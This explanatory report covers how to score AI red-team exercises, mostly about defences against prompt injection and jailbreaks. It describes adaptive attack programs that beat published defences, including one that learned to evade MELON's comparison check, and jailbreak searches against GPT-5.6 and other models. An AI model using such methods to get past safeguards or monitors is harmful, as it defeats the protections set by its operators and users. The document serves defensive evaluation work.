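For Fable 5, Anthropic has opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for possible cyber jailbreaks, but has not published comparable figures on hours and successes. An early claim about the model shows why the rule for what counts as a success has to be set before effort is measured. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards and disagreed, concluding that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But without an agreed rule, there is no set point at which to stop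 timing an attack, so neither side can state how much effort a success took.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Effort also depends on whether the attackers are allowed to adapt to the defence. A fixed attack comes from an existing collection, such as last year's successful e-mails, while attackers tailor an adaptive attack to the defence it faces. Testing with fixed attacks takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it measures how well a new defence works against attackers who have never seen it.

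*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with a method they expected to suit it. In these methods, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

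| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text with a second model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76% |

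Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that chose either defense on that evidence would have expected almost complete protection.

MELON's result shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the design. In its second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless one. If the model still takes the same actions, they must have come from instructions hidden in the text. The 76% rate comes from attacks designed without knowledge of this check. When the researchers gave the attacking program full details of MELON, it learned to write instructions that worked only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95%.

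The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks succeeded in none, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants because their score is a best-of-*K* result from hundreds of people. It is still good evidence that a defence that withstands automated attacks may fail against human attackers.

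Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attackers' computing power, because they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. The 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign therefore doesn't show whether an attacker would need an hour or a month. Some attacks also used the detector's confidence score as feedback, which real attackers may not see. The tests differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. The paper still makes a strong case against the original near-zero rates, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scorer.

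Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. A defence that raises the time a successful attack takes from five minutes to five hours has some value, even if a patient attacker succeeds nearly 100% of the time. A test that sets no limit on attackers' effort cannot detect this benefit.

### Who moves last

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how the order of moves affects a score. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search hardly reduced the model's hacking ability: with blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks in a test called CyberGym with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the same jailbreak succeeded on 0%.

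That 0% shows that the defenders' repair worked against one attack, which nobody then changed to get around it. AISI, which could adapt, kept finding other attacks.

People buy or attack a finished product after its developers have done their work, so a robustness test should normally let the attackers go last. Suppose the blue team in the payments exercise updates its filters after the red team has found 30 e-mails that work. Resending those 30 to confirm that none gets through is a sensible check on the repair. To measure robustness, the red team then needs a fresh budget of, say, 20 hours against the updated filters. If it finds a new e-mail that works after five hours, that time is a better guide to what the update achieved than the result of resending the original 30.

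In real use, an active blue team can respond to attacks, so the time defenders need to stop a new attack matters as well as the time attackers need to find it. If attackers need 6 hours and defenders need 48, and each side starts as soon as the other finishes, the assistant is vulnerable for 48 of every 54 hours, or 89% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one hour reduces this to 14%. An exercise scored only on the attackers' hours would not show that improvement, because the next attack would still take 6 hours to find.

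### Repeated rounds in RvB

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this exchange in *RvB* by having AI agents attack and repair the same system over several rounds. Their main result is a "defense success rate" of 90% in one experiment and 45% in the other, but the two percentages measure different things.

The first experiment used ten selected vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program. In each round, a red agent probed the program and wrote a report on what it had broken, and a blue agent used the report to change the code. A defence counted as successful if the attack failed and the program still worked. After five rounds, the blue agent had successfully defended against nine of the ten vulnerabilities.

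Requiring a working program was a good choice. In a comparison without an attacker, cooperating agents stopped attacks by breaking the service in up to 60% of cases, while the blue agent in the red-blue version never did. But the rule also gives the defence credit when the red agent isn't good enough to exploit a flaw. Each of the ten flaws is worth ten percentage points, and because the researchers selected them, 90% is not an estimate for software in general.

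The researchers also cite the rise in the red agent's successful exploits from five to seven as a sign of its growing ability. But that number is a running total, so it can never fall, and any new exploit would have raised it even if the agent had got worse.

In the second experiment, the red agent tried to jailbreak Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model that the researchers chose partly because its safety training was weak. A separate guardrail checked incoming requests, and the blue agent added rules to it after each round. Here the defence succeeded if the red agent could not find a working jailbreak for a harmful request within about 30 attempts. The defence's success rate rose from 0% to 45% by the fourth round, so the red agent still succeeded for 55% of the requests.

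The attacker moved last because it wrote new attacks against the current guardrail in every round. The same final guardrail stopped 99% of the fixed requests from one outside collection and 100% from another. The gap between 45% and 99% resembles, on a small scale, what Nasr and colleagues found, although the fixed requests also came from different sources and may have been easier to recognise.

The RvB study also measures effort, but only for requests on which the attacker succeeded. For those, the average number of attempts before a successful jailbreak rose from 1.5 to 11.09, about seven times as many. If the attacker used all 30 attempts on each of the 45% of requests where it failed, it made an average of 0.55 × 11.09 + 0.45 × 30, or about 19.6, attempts per request. Dividing by the 55% success rate gives about 36 attempts per success. By this measure the attacker's effort rose about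 24-fold, so the published figure understates how much the guardrail had improved.

### Separating the attackers' skill from the system's strength

The hours and attempts that a successful attack takes still depend on who is attacking. For example, two payments assistants might be equally strong, with novices defeating each one 10% of the time and experts 40% of the time. If 80% of the first assistant's attackers are novices and the rest are experts, its attackers will succeed 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% of the time. If only 20% of the second assistant's attackers are novices, they will succeed 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% of the time. The second assistant will look about twice as easy to defeat because more of its attackers are experts.

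The simplest remedy is to report results for novices and experts separately. The company can then apply the same mix to both assistants. With half novices and half experts, both assistants have a rate of 25%. The organisers have to classify people before the exercise, for example by their results on a practice system, because it would be circular to call someone an expert for defeating the assistant.

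With many attackers and systems, a statistical model can separate the two influences:

logit *P* = attacker skill − system strength − scenario difficulty

*P* is the probability that the attack succeeds, and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, *P* / (1 − *P*). Chess ratings similarly predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. In the example, the novices' 10% corresponds to a logit of −2.20 and the experts' 40% to −0.41, so the experts are 1.79 points more skilled. If the company strengthens the assistant by one point, the model predicts that novices will succeed about 4% of the time and experts about 20%. A harder scenario, such as one in which the red team must imitate a known supplier, lowers the chances in the same way.

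The model works only if the data connect the systems. If one red team attacks only assistant A and another attacks only assistant B, no calculation can separate the teams' skill from the assistants' robustness. The remedy, as for Locked Shields, is to have the same people attack both assistants, so that differences in their skill largely cancel out. Not every team has to attack every assistant, because if one team attacks A and B and another attacks B and C, the results on B link A to C.

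People learn from their first target, so half of the attackers who test both systems should start with A and half with B. If each person has time for only one target, the organisers can assign people to systems at random. Letting attackers choose is much worse, because the best ones may pick the system with the largest prize, and that system will then look weaker than it is.

Random pairing prevents systematic bias, but groups can still differ in skill by chance. If ten people drawn at random from a pool of half experts and half novices attack an assistant, the number of experts will typically differ from five by one or two. Each extra expert raises the group's expected success rate by three percentage points, so chance alone can easily shift that rate by five points. It is better to divide the pool into experts and novices first, then randomly assign five of each to every assistant.

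The model represents skill as a single number, which is often too simple. Anthropic's severity scale distinguishes expertise in hacking from expertise in getting round an AI model's safeguards, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who has spent years on invoice fraud might defeat one assistant but fail against another, while a jailbreak specialist might get the opposite results. In that case, neither assistant is stronger overall. The organisers can use a separate skill score for each type of attack, but they then need more attackers to estimate the scores.

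Skill can also change over time. OpenAI notes that outside red teamers who return for successive launches build up knowledge and techniques. If their skill and the model's robustness rise by the same amount, their success rate stays the same and doesn't show that the model improved. Having the team attack the old model again alongside the new one would reveal the improvement.

If nobody defeats a system, the model's best estimate of its strength is infinite. The organisers should then report a lower limit instead, along with the attackers' skill and the hours they spent.

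### Who takes part in public exercises

Large public exercises attract people with the range of skill that such a model needs, but their organisers rarely recruit with measurement in mind. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises. The first was part of a NIST pilot programme in autumn 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models give harmful dietary advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the endings of films.

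The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as security specialists, to find harms that a developer's own staff might overlook. This is a good reason to recruit widely, but it means the mix of skills depends on who volunteers. The number enrolled is also a poor denominator for a success rate, since some people who sign up never make a serious attempt. Anthropic's figure of 183 for its bounty counts only active participants, so it cannot be compared with the enrolment figure as a measure of effort.

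The second exercise took place at a security conference that October, and its organisers chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the first, who were the top 7% of those enrolled. The paper gives no success rates for either event. Even if it did, comparing them would mix the effect of the attackers' skill with the effect of the systems' strength. Some of the 30 will also have been lucky in the first exercise, so their scores from it would overstate their skill in the second.

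The third exercise tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages across Asia and the Pacific. In such a test, a person who speaks the language and knows the local stereotypes may do better than a professional hacker, so the organisers cannot reuse a ranking of attackers from an English-language contest.

A company that invited the public to attack its payments assistant would probably attract many puzzle-solvers and few working fraudsters, so any forecast based on the score would need to account for the mix of real attackers. The company could still learn a good deal by giving every participant the same short practice target first, grouping them by practice score, randomly assigning the people in each group to different versions of the assistant, and logging the hours of everyone who tried, including those who gave up.

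## How to score detection, false alarms and usefulness together

The time an attacker needs does not show what a defence costs everyone else. Besides blocking attacks, a blue team has to notice them, limit the damage when one succeeds, repair the weakness, and keep the system usable for people with ordinary work to do. Each of these needs its own measure. For the payments assistant, they could be:

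| Task | Measure |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of attacks that the blue team flags before money leaves, and minutes from the e-mail's arrival to the alarm |
| False alarms | Share of genuine e-mails and payments that it flags |
| Damage limitation | Money lost after recoveries, as a share of what the thieves would have kept if nobody had responded |
| Repair | Share of new variants of a successful attack that fail after the fix, and hours taken to make it |
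| Ordinary work | Share of genuine invoices paid correctly and on time, both on quiet days and during attacks |

Two blue teams with the same attack success rate can differ widely in how quickly they detect attacks and how much money is lost. Suppose each lets through three fraudulent payments of $20,000 each. One team notices within 20 minutes and the bank recalls two of the payments, so the company loses $20,000. The other team notices at the end of the month, and its company loses all $60,000.

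The repair measure uses new variants of the attacks, as in repeated red-blue rounds. The ordinary work should include legitimate messages that look suspicious, such as a real supplier writing from a new address or asking the company to use a new payment portal. If every instruction in the test e-mails is malicious, a filter that deletes all instructions will get a perfect score.

### Secure agents that cannot do their job

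Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested defences on agents with e-mail, banking, shopping and other tools. The agents had 60 ordinary tasks, which the researchers combined with hidden malicious instructions to make 560 attack cases. Every task also contained a helpful instruction from a third party and required the agent to change its plan along the way. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o:

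| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards text that a second model flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Discards text that a second model flags | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
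| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack and completed no tasks, so a score based only on attacks would put it first. The test was unusually hard for CaMeL, which writes its program before reading any e-mails or web pages. On AgentDojo, an older test in which only six of 97 tasks require a change of plan, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and still completed many tasks. A company whose assistant follows the same steps for every invoice might therefore find CaMeL more useful than this table suggests.

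PromptGuard2 shows why the company should also measure ordinary work during attacks. When it detects a malicious instruction, it discards the whole text, including information the agent needs. If the payments assistant reads its inbox as a single block of text, one malicious e-mail could cause PromptGuard2 to discard every genuine invoice. The attacker would steal nothing but could still stop the company from paying its suppliers.

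Li and colleagues used a fixed attack template, and they think many newer models have been trained on it. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) let an attacking model refine each attack over up to 12 rounds. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks with phone and web apps, the undefended agent completed 82.5% of tasks and half of the attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, the agent completed 70.5% of tasks and 22.9% of attacks succeeded. With Spotlighting, a much simpler defense, it completed 80.4% of tasks and 25.0% of attacks succeeded.

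The percentages fit a set of 48 attacks, so DRIFT stopped only one more than Spotlighting. DRIFT also used 82% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than the undefended agent, while Spotlighting used 9% more. DRIFT had looked far more secure in *AgentDyn*, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so adaptive attacks may not explain the whole change. Wang and colleagues found no defence that did well on both security and ordinary work.

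A defence can also do more harm than the attacks it prevents. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks on an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro agent succeeded less than 10% of the time. The PIGuard defence cut this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

*LivePI* (2026) reports a better combination for an agent with access to e-mail accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Its defence stopped every attack, and on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks it sent 0.89% of actions for review and blocked 0.11%. But the developers wrote seven of the defence's rules for the resources in their test, then reran their existing attacks. Stopping all of those attacks is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop attackers who know its rules.

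### Defenders on Hack The Box

The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* show how much a defender's success rate depends on how success is defined. In each of 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online security training platform, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own while attacking the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.

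A team earned 100 points for capturing a flag that an ordinary user of the opposing machine could read and 200 for one that only its administrator could read. It could also earn 200 points for keeping its own services available. The researchers separately recorded whether each attacking agent broke in and whether each defending agent patched at least one flaw.

Attackers broke into the opposing machine in 13 of 46 attempts, or 28.3%. The table uses Fisher's exact test to compare this rate with the defenders' success rate under three definitions of successful defence. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if attack and defence were equally likely to succeed.

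| Definition of successful defence | Teams | Rate | 95% confidence interval | *p*-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 40–68% | 0.019 |
| Also kept services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 14–38% | 0.81 |
| Also suffered no intrusion | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 8–28% | 0.21 |

Defenders did better than attackers under the loosest definition. Under the stricter ones, the difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two sides were equal. Under the strictest definition, the plausible range runs from attackers doing 4 percentage points worse than defenders to 30 points better.

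The test also assumes that the 46 teams are independent, but both teams in a match defended the same kind of machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did. Comparing patches with break-ins match by match accounts for this and gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, so the evidence for the defenders' lead on the loosest definition is a little weaker than it appears.

It is also unclear how far the comparison applies to attack and defence in general. The defending agent had the administrator's password for its machine, while the attacking agent had only a network address. Patching one flaw may leave others open, but an attacker needs only one to break in. The agents sometimes needed human help, and all ran on the same model, which is now old.

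The drop from 54.3% to 23.9% is more informative. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and interrupted a service. However, requiring full availability is strict. If teams needed only 80% of the availability points, 16 would qualify instead of 11, and the rate would be 35%.

Teams that patched a flaw and kept full service were not broken into less often. Attackers got into four of their 11 machines and nine of the other 35. The numbers are small, and some of the patches may have come after the break-in, but counting patches is a poor substitute for counting intrusions.

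The platform's total score hid most of this. Twelve matches were draws. In one of them, a team captured a flag but lost 100 availability points, so it tied at 200 with a team that had captured nothing. In ten of the other 11 matches, the teams captured equal numbers of flags and availability decided the winner. In one of those ten, a team found and patched a flaw but lost 29 availability points, and was beaten by a team that had neither found nor patched one. In the remaining match, a team captured both flags and won by 350 points to 100, although it kept only 50 of its 200 availability points.

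### Scoring an attack that the defence blocked

When a filter blocks an attack, the exercise normally ends, and nobody learns whether the attack would have worked. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena that tests this, where an attacking program and a defending program compete over a chatbot. If the defender blocks a message, the arena still sends it to the chatbot and a judge scores the reply, but the attacker never receives that reply. The chatbot holds invented secrets, such as account numbers, so the judge can check whether a leak is real.

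The arena also records whether the defence blocked the message, the defence altered the reply, the chatbot refused by itself, or the attack succeeded. Without this record, a weak defence can score well just because the chatbot is cautious. In one run of 30 rounds, a minimal filter had a defence rate of 1.000, even though it blocked nothing and the chatbot refused every request. The rate fell to 0.000 when only the filter's own actions counted as defences.

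That stricter rate still credits a defence for blocking attacks that would have failed anyway. A better measure uses the replies to blocked attacks. Suppose the red team sends the payments assistant 100 malicious e-mails. The filter blocks 60, and three of the other 40 produce a payment. The company then runs the 60 blocked e-mails on a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy bank account, and 12 of them produce a payment.

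Without the filter there would have been 15 thefts, and the filter prevented 12 of them, or 80%. The company could also report that 97% of attacks failed or that the filter blocked 60%, but the 80% figure is the best of the three for deciding whether to keep the filter. The company should test each e-mail several times.

The evidence from *ACEA* is thin. Its main results use one attacking program, 30 rounds for each combination of defence and chatbot, and a language model as judge. Three runs of the same combination gave attack success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. The arena did not record which model ran each chatbot, so the researchers had to work this out from server logs.

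Differences between chatbots were larger than this variation. With the weakest defence, attacks never succeeded against one chatbot and succeeded in 70% of rounds against another. Shen and colleagues conclude that measuring a defence requires a chatbot that attackers can defeat. They also point out that judging attacks by replies nobody received may overstate the danger in real use. For example, a thief's e-mail may get through the filter, but the bank may stop the transfer.

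### Why most alarms are false in ordinary use

An exercise contains far more attacks than an ordinary week, which makes a detector's alarms look much more reliable than they will be. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious e-mails and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. For a million e-mails, the results are:

| | Exercise: half are attacks | Ordinary use: 1 in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
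| Attacks | 500,000 | 100 |
| Attacks caught | 450,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 98.9% | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, changes because normal e-mails are so much more common in ordinary use. If π is the share of e-mails that are attacks, then:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

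TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates, here 90% and 1%. Catching every attack would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one normal e-mail in 11,000. Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

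Tests of AI agents still tend to ignore how common attacks are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. Where the test data mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were abnormal, and no evaluation varied this share. One of the researchers' own detectors gave a hijacked session a higher score than a normal one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would still raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

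A detector's precision also depends on which normal cases are in the test. Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious, and the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. The company should therefore estimate false alarms from its own e-mail and test difficult cases separately.

False alarms also add up over a task, as an attacker's chances do over repeated attempts. If an assistant reads 20 documents to settle an invoice and the detector wrongly flags 1% of documents, then, assuming the errors are independent, false alarms will interrupt about 18% of tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports the share of tasks with at least one false alarm and the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of harmless texts.

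A detector with low precision may still be worth using. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the 10,089 alarms in the example take about 841 hours, or a little over nine hours for each attack caught. That could be worthwhile if a typical theft costs $20,000, provided staff still check carefully after a hundred false alarms in a row. An exercise in which half the e-mails are malicious does not test whether staff would stay careful through that many false alarms.

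*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions. Suppose one e-mail in 100 asks for a payment to a new bank account, and all the attacks are among them. If the detector checks only these e-mails and its error rates stay the same, it raises 99 false alarms instead of 9,999, and 47.6% of its alarms are real. In practice, its false alarm rate would probably rise somewhat, because genuine requests of this kind look more like fraud than other e-mails do.

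### Totals, minimum standards and profiles

Organisers can combine these measures into a weighted total, set a minimum standard for each one, or publish them all separately. Locked Shields gives uptime and attacks equal weight so that a team cannot win by switching everything off, but a weighted total prevents this only if the weights are suitable. If an organiser scores the *AgentDyn* defences by giving 70% of the weight to the share of attacks stopped and 30% to the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, CaMeL beats Spotlighting by 70.0 to 67.2 even though it completes no tasks.

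Minimum standards prevent this, because strength on one measure can't make up for failure on another. If a defence had to complete at least half of the tasks and let through no more than 5% of attacks, none of the defences in the *AgentDyn* table would pass. That result is useful because a weighted total always ranks some defence first, even if every candidate is unfit for use.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors to recognise malicious instructions and tested them against two minimum standards. A detector had to achieve an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, of at least 0.95, and flag no more than 10% of a set of harmless but security-related messages. No detector met both standards at any setting, and even the lowest false alarm rates averaged more than 20%. The F1 score alone did not reveal these false alarms, because a detector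 that scored above 0.98 still flagged about a third of the harmless messages.

The main weakness of minimum standards is that small changes in the threshold can change results a lot. On Hack The Box, lowering the availability requirement from 100% to 80% raised the defenders' success rate by 11 percentage points. Organisers should choose thresholds before the exercise, based on what the company can tolerate, and report the margin by which each defence passed or failed. With only 60 tasks, a measured completion rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a narrow pass may be luck.

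As with Locked Shields, publishing separate results can reveal problems that a single score would miss. Anthropic reported that the prototype classifiers in its first bug bounty, which nobody fully defeated, refused about 44% of traffic on its Claude.ai service. The hours people spent attacking the prototype would not have revealed this. For a later comparison of four versions, Anthropic reported the time testers needed to find a serious weakness, the number of such weaknesses per thousand queries, the computing required, and the refusal rate on real traffic.

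To choose which defence to install, the company needs minimum standards as well as a profile. It can reject any defence that fails those standards, then choose among the rest by cost or by whichever measure matters most to it.

### Finding the weakest defence that is enough

Since stronger defences usually make ordinary work harder, a company may want the weakest one that meets its standards. It can find this by testing several levels of defence against equally skilled attackers with the same budget. Suppose the payments company will accept no more than two successes for 30 fraud goals and wants at least 90% of genuine invoices paid the same day. It might get these results:

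| Defence | Fraud goals achieved | Invoices paid the same day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assistant alone | 11 of 30 | 99% |
| With an e-mail filter | 6 of 30 | 97% |
| Filter, plus a hold on payments to new bank accounts | 1 of 30 | 93% |
| Filter and hold, plus a clerk who approves every payment | 0 of 30 | 71% |

The hold on new accounts is enough, and adding the clerk would make the system fail the standard for ordinary work. But with one success in 30, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, so the company should test that level on more goals before relying on it.

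*ACEA* reports a small comparison of this kind. A three-stage defence for one chatbot let no attacks through in 90 rounds, whether it ran on a large model or on one about 40 times smaller. The smaller model may therefore have been enough, although a minimal filter let through only 4% to 13% of attacks on the same chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot refused most of them itself.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a related design for exercises funded by the US government. Specialists would try to plant hidden behaviour in advanced AI models, using copies of the developers' training systems. They would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time in the early rounds, then lose these advantages in later rounds. The aim is to find the minimum defence that lets blue teams detect and block such attacks.

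As described, the design varies the attackers' advantages but keeps the defence fixed, so it would show how strong an attacker a given defence can withstand. To find the weakest adequate defence, the organisers would also have to repeat the rounds with parts of the defence removed. They would need new attackers for the later rounds, because a red team that studied the defences in round one would still know them in round two.

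## From an exercise score to expected harm in deployment

An attack success rate of 3% could mean one stolen payment in ten years or ten in a day, depending on how many people attack the assistant. To turn the rate into an estimate of deployment risk, a company needs information that the exercise cannot provide.

### Attackers, chances and losses

For each class of attacker, the company has to estimate how many attacks to expect, how likely an attack is to succeed at the effort those attackers will spend, and how much harm a success does. The expected harm is the sum over all classes:

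expected harm = Σ (number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success)

Suppose two kinds of people attack the payments assistant. Opportunists spend an hour on a fake invoice and steal $5,000 if it works. Specialists spend a week studying the company and its suppliers, and steal $100,000 if they succeed. The company expects 1,000 attacks a year from opportunists and ten from specialists, and it can buy either of two assistants.

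| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opportunists' chance of success | 0.2% | 1% |
| Specialists' chance of success | 40% | 20% |
| Successful attacks per year | 6 | 12 |
| Expected loss to opportunists | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss to specialists | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total expected loss** | **$410,000** | **$250,000** |

Half as many attacks succeed against A as against B, but A's expected loss is 64% higher. With only one specialist a year, A would be the safer choice, with an expected loss of $50,000 against $70,000 for B. The expected losses are equal at two specialists per 1,000 opportunists. The company can therefore choose B if it is fairly sure that it will face more than two, even if it has no idea whether to expect eight or twelve.

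The exercise mainly helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. The company has to use its mail records and its bank's fraud reports to estimate the number of attacks, and its payment limits and the share of stolen money that the bank usually recovers to estimate the harm. It should also look at the largest plausible loss, because the formula counts one theft of $1 million the same as 200 thefts of $5,000, and a small company might survive only the smaller thefts.

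Skilled attackers can do so much better than unskilled ones that a single success rate for everybody is often useless. Timm and colleagues searched leading models for universal jailbreaks, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as a random search. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither search found any, so the results don't show how low the chance of success is.

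### What zero successes prove

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and every one fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A higher success rate would make it even less likely, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%. When every attempt fails, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

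If a red team fails 300 times in a row, the upper limit on its success rate is about 1%. At that limit, attackers who automate 10,000 attempts a day would succeed about 100 times a day. The true rate could also be zero, since 300 failures are consistent with both rates. To lower the limit to one success a day, the red team would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

Kaur calculates how many clean trials different claims require. The middle column below gives the number needed to put the 95% upper limit at a given harm rate. The last column gives the number needed for a stricter test, in which the clean trials must shift the odds between that harm rate and half of it by a factor of 100 towards the lower rate. Kaur derives that factor for a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

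| Harm rate | Clean trials for a 95% limit | Clean trials to shift the odds 100-fold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A collection of that size provides a good deal of information about harms that occur once in 100 attempts, but almost none about those that occur once in 10,000.

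Even a test with one failure can be evidence that a system has a low harm rate. In a test of 520 prompts, a system with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful responses on average. By Kaur's figures, a result with no harmful responses favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, and a result with one still favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. When the rates are ten times lower, 0.05% and 0.1%, a result with no harmful responses favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

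These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that those risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

### Three hundred attempts by ten people

The 1% limit also requires the 300 attempts to be independent, which they rarely are. If ten people make 30 attempts each, one who expects urgent messages from the director to work may send 30 of them. If the assistant ignores the first because it never acts on urgency, it will probably ignore the other 29 too.

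Statisticians describe this overlap with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts by one person are no more alike in outcome than attempts by different people, and 1 if all of a person's attempts succeed or fail together. With *n* attempts in total and *m* per person, the number of independent attempts is roughly:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

| ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper limit after no successes |
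|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the usual formula is only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. The company cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because every attempt had the same outcome. It has to take ρ from an earlier exercise in which some attacks worked, or show how the limit changes with ρ, as in the table.

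For attackers who adapt, Kaur goes further and counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each message depends on the response to the last. A second trial requires a different person who knows nothing of the first attempt. By this rule, the 3,000 hours of failed attacks in Anthropic's first bug bounty were at most 183 trials, one per active participant. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is then about 1.6% for similar participants with the same amount of time.

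A few red team campaigns can provide as much evidence as many individual prompts, because a good red team rarely fails against a weak assistant, while a single prompt usually does. Suppose a red team succeeds in 90% of campaigns against a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant, but in only 10% against a version the company considers acceptable. One failed campaign against the new assistant then favours "acceptable" over "weak" by 9 to 1. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if the weak version had a harm rate of 0.1% and the acceptable version 0.05%.

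If the same team also broke the acceptable version 85% of the time, one failure to break the system would favour "acceptable" over "weak" by only 1.5 to 1. An attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a team is good at exposing weak systems or simply breaks everything. The company therefore needs to try its red team on both a weak and an acceptable version before it can interpret a failure.

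Companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to do these calculations. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can calculate the share of prompts that drew a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

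### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

When some attacks succeed, a company can try to predict what would happen if attackers kept going. Suppose it can make only 100 attempts at each fraud goal but wants to know the result after 1,000. Applying the best-of-*K* formula to each goal's observed success rate underestimates the risk, because a goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, and the formula then predicts that no attempt at that goal will ever succeed.

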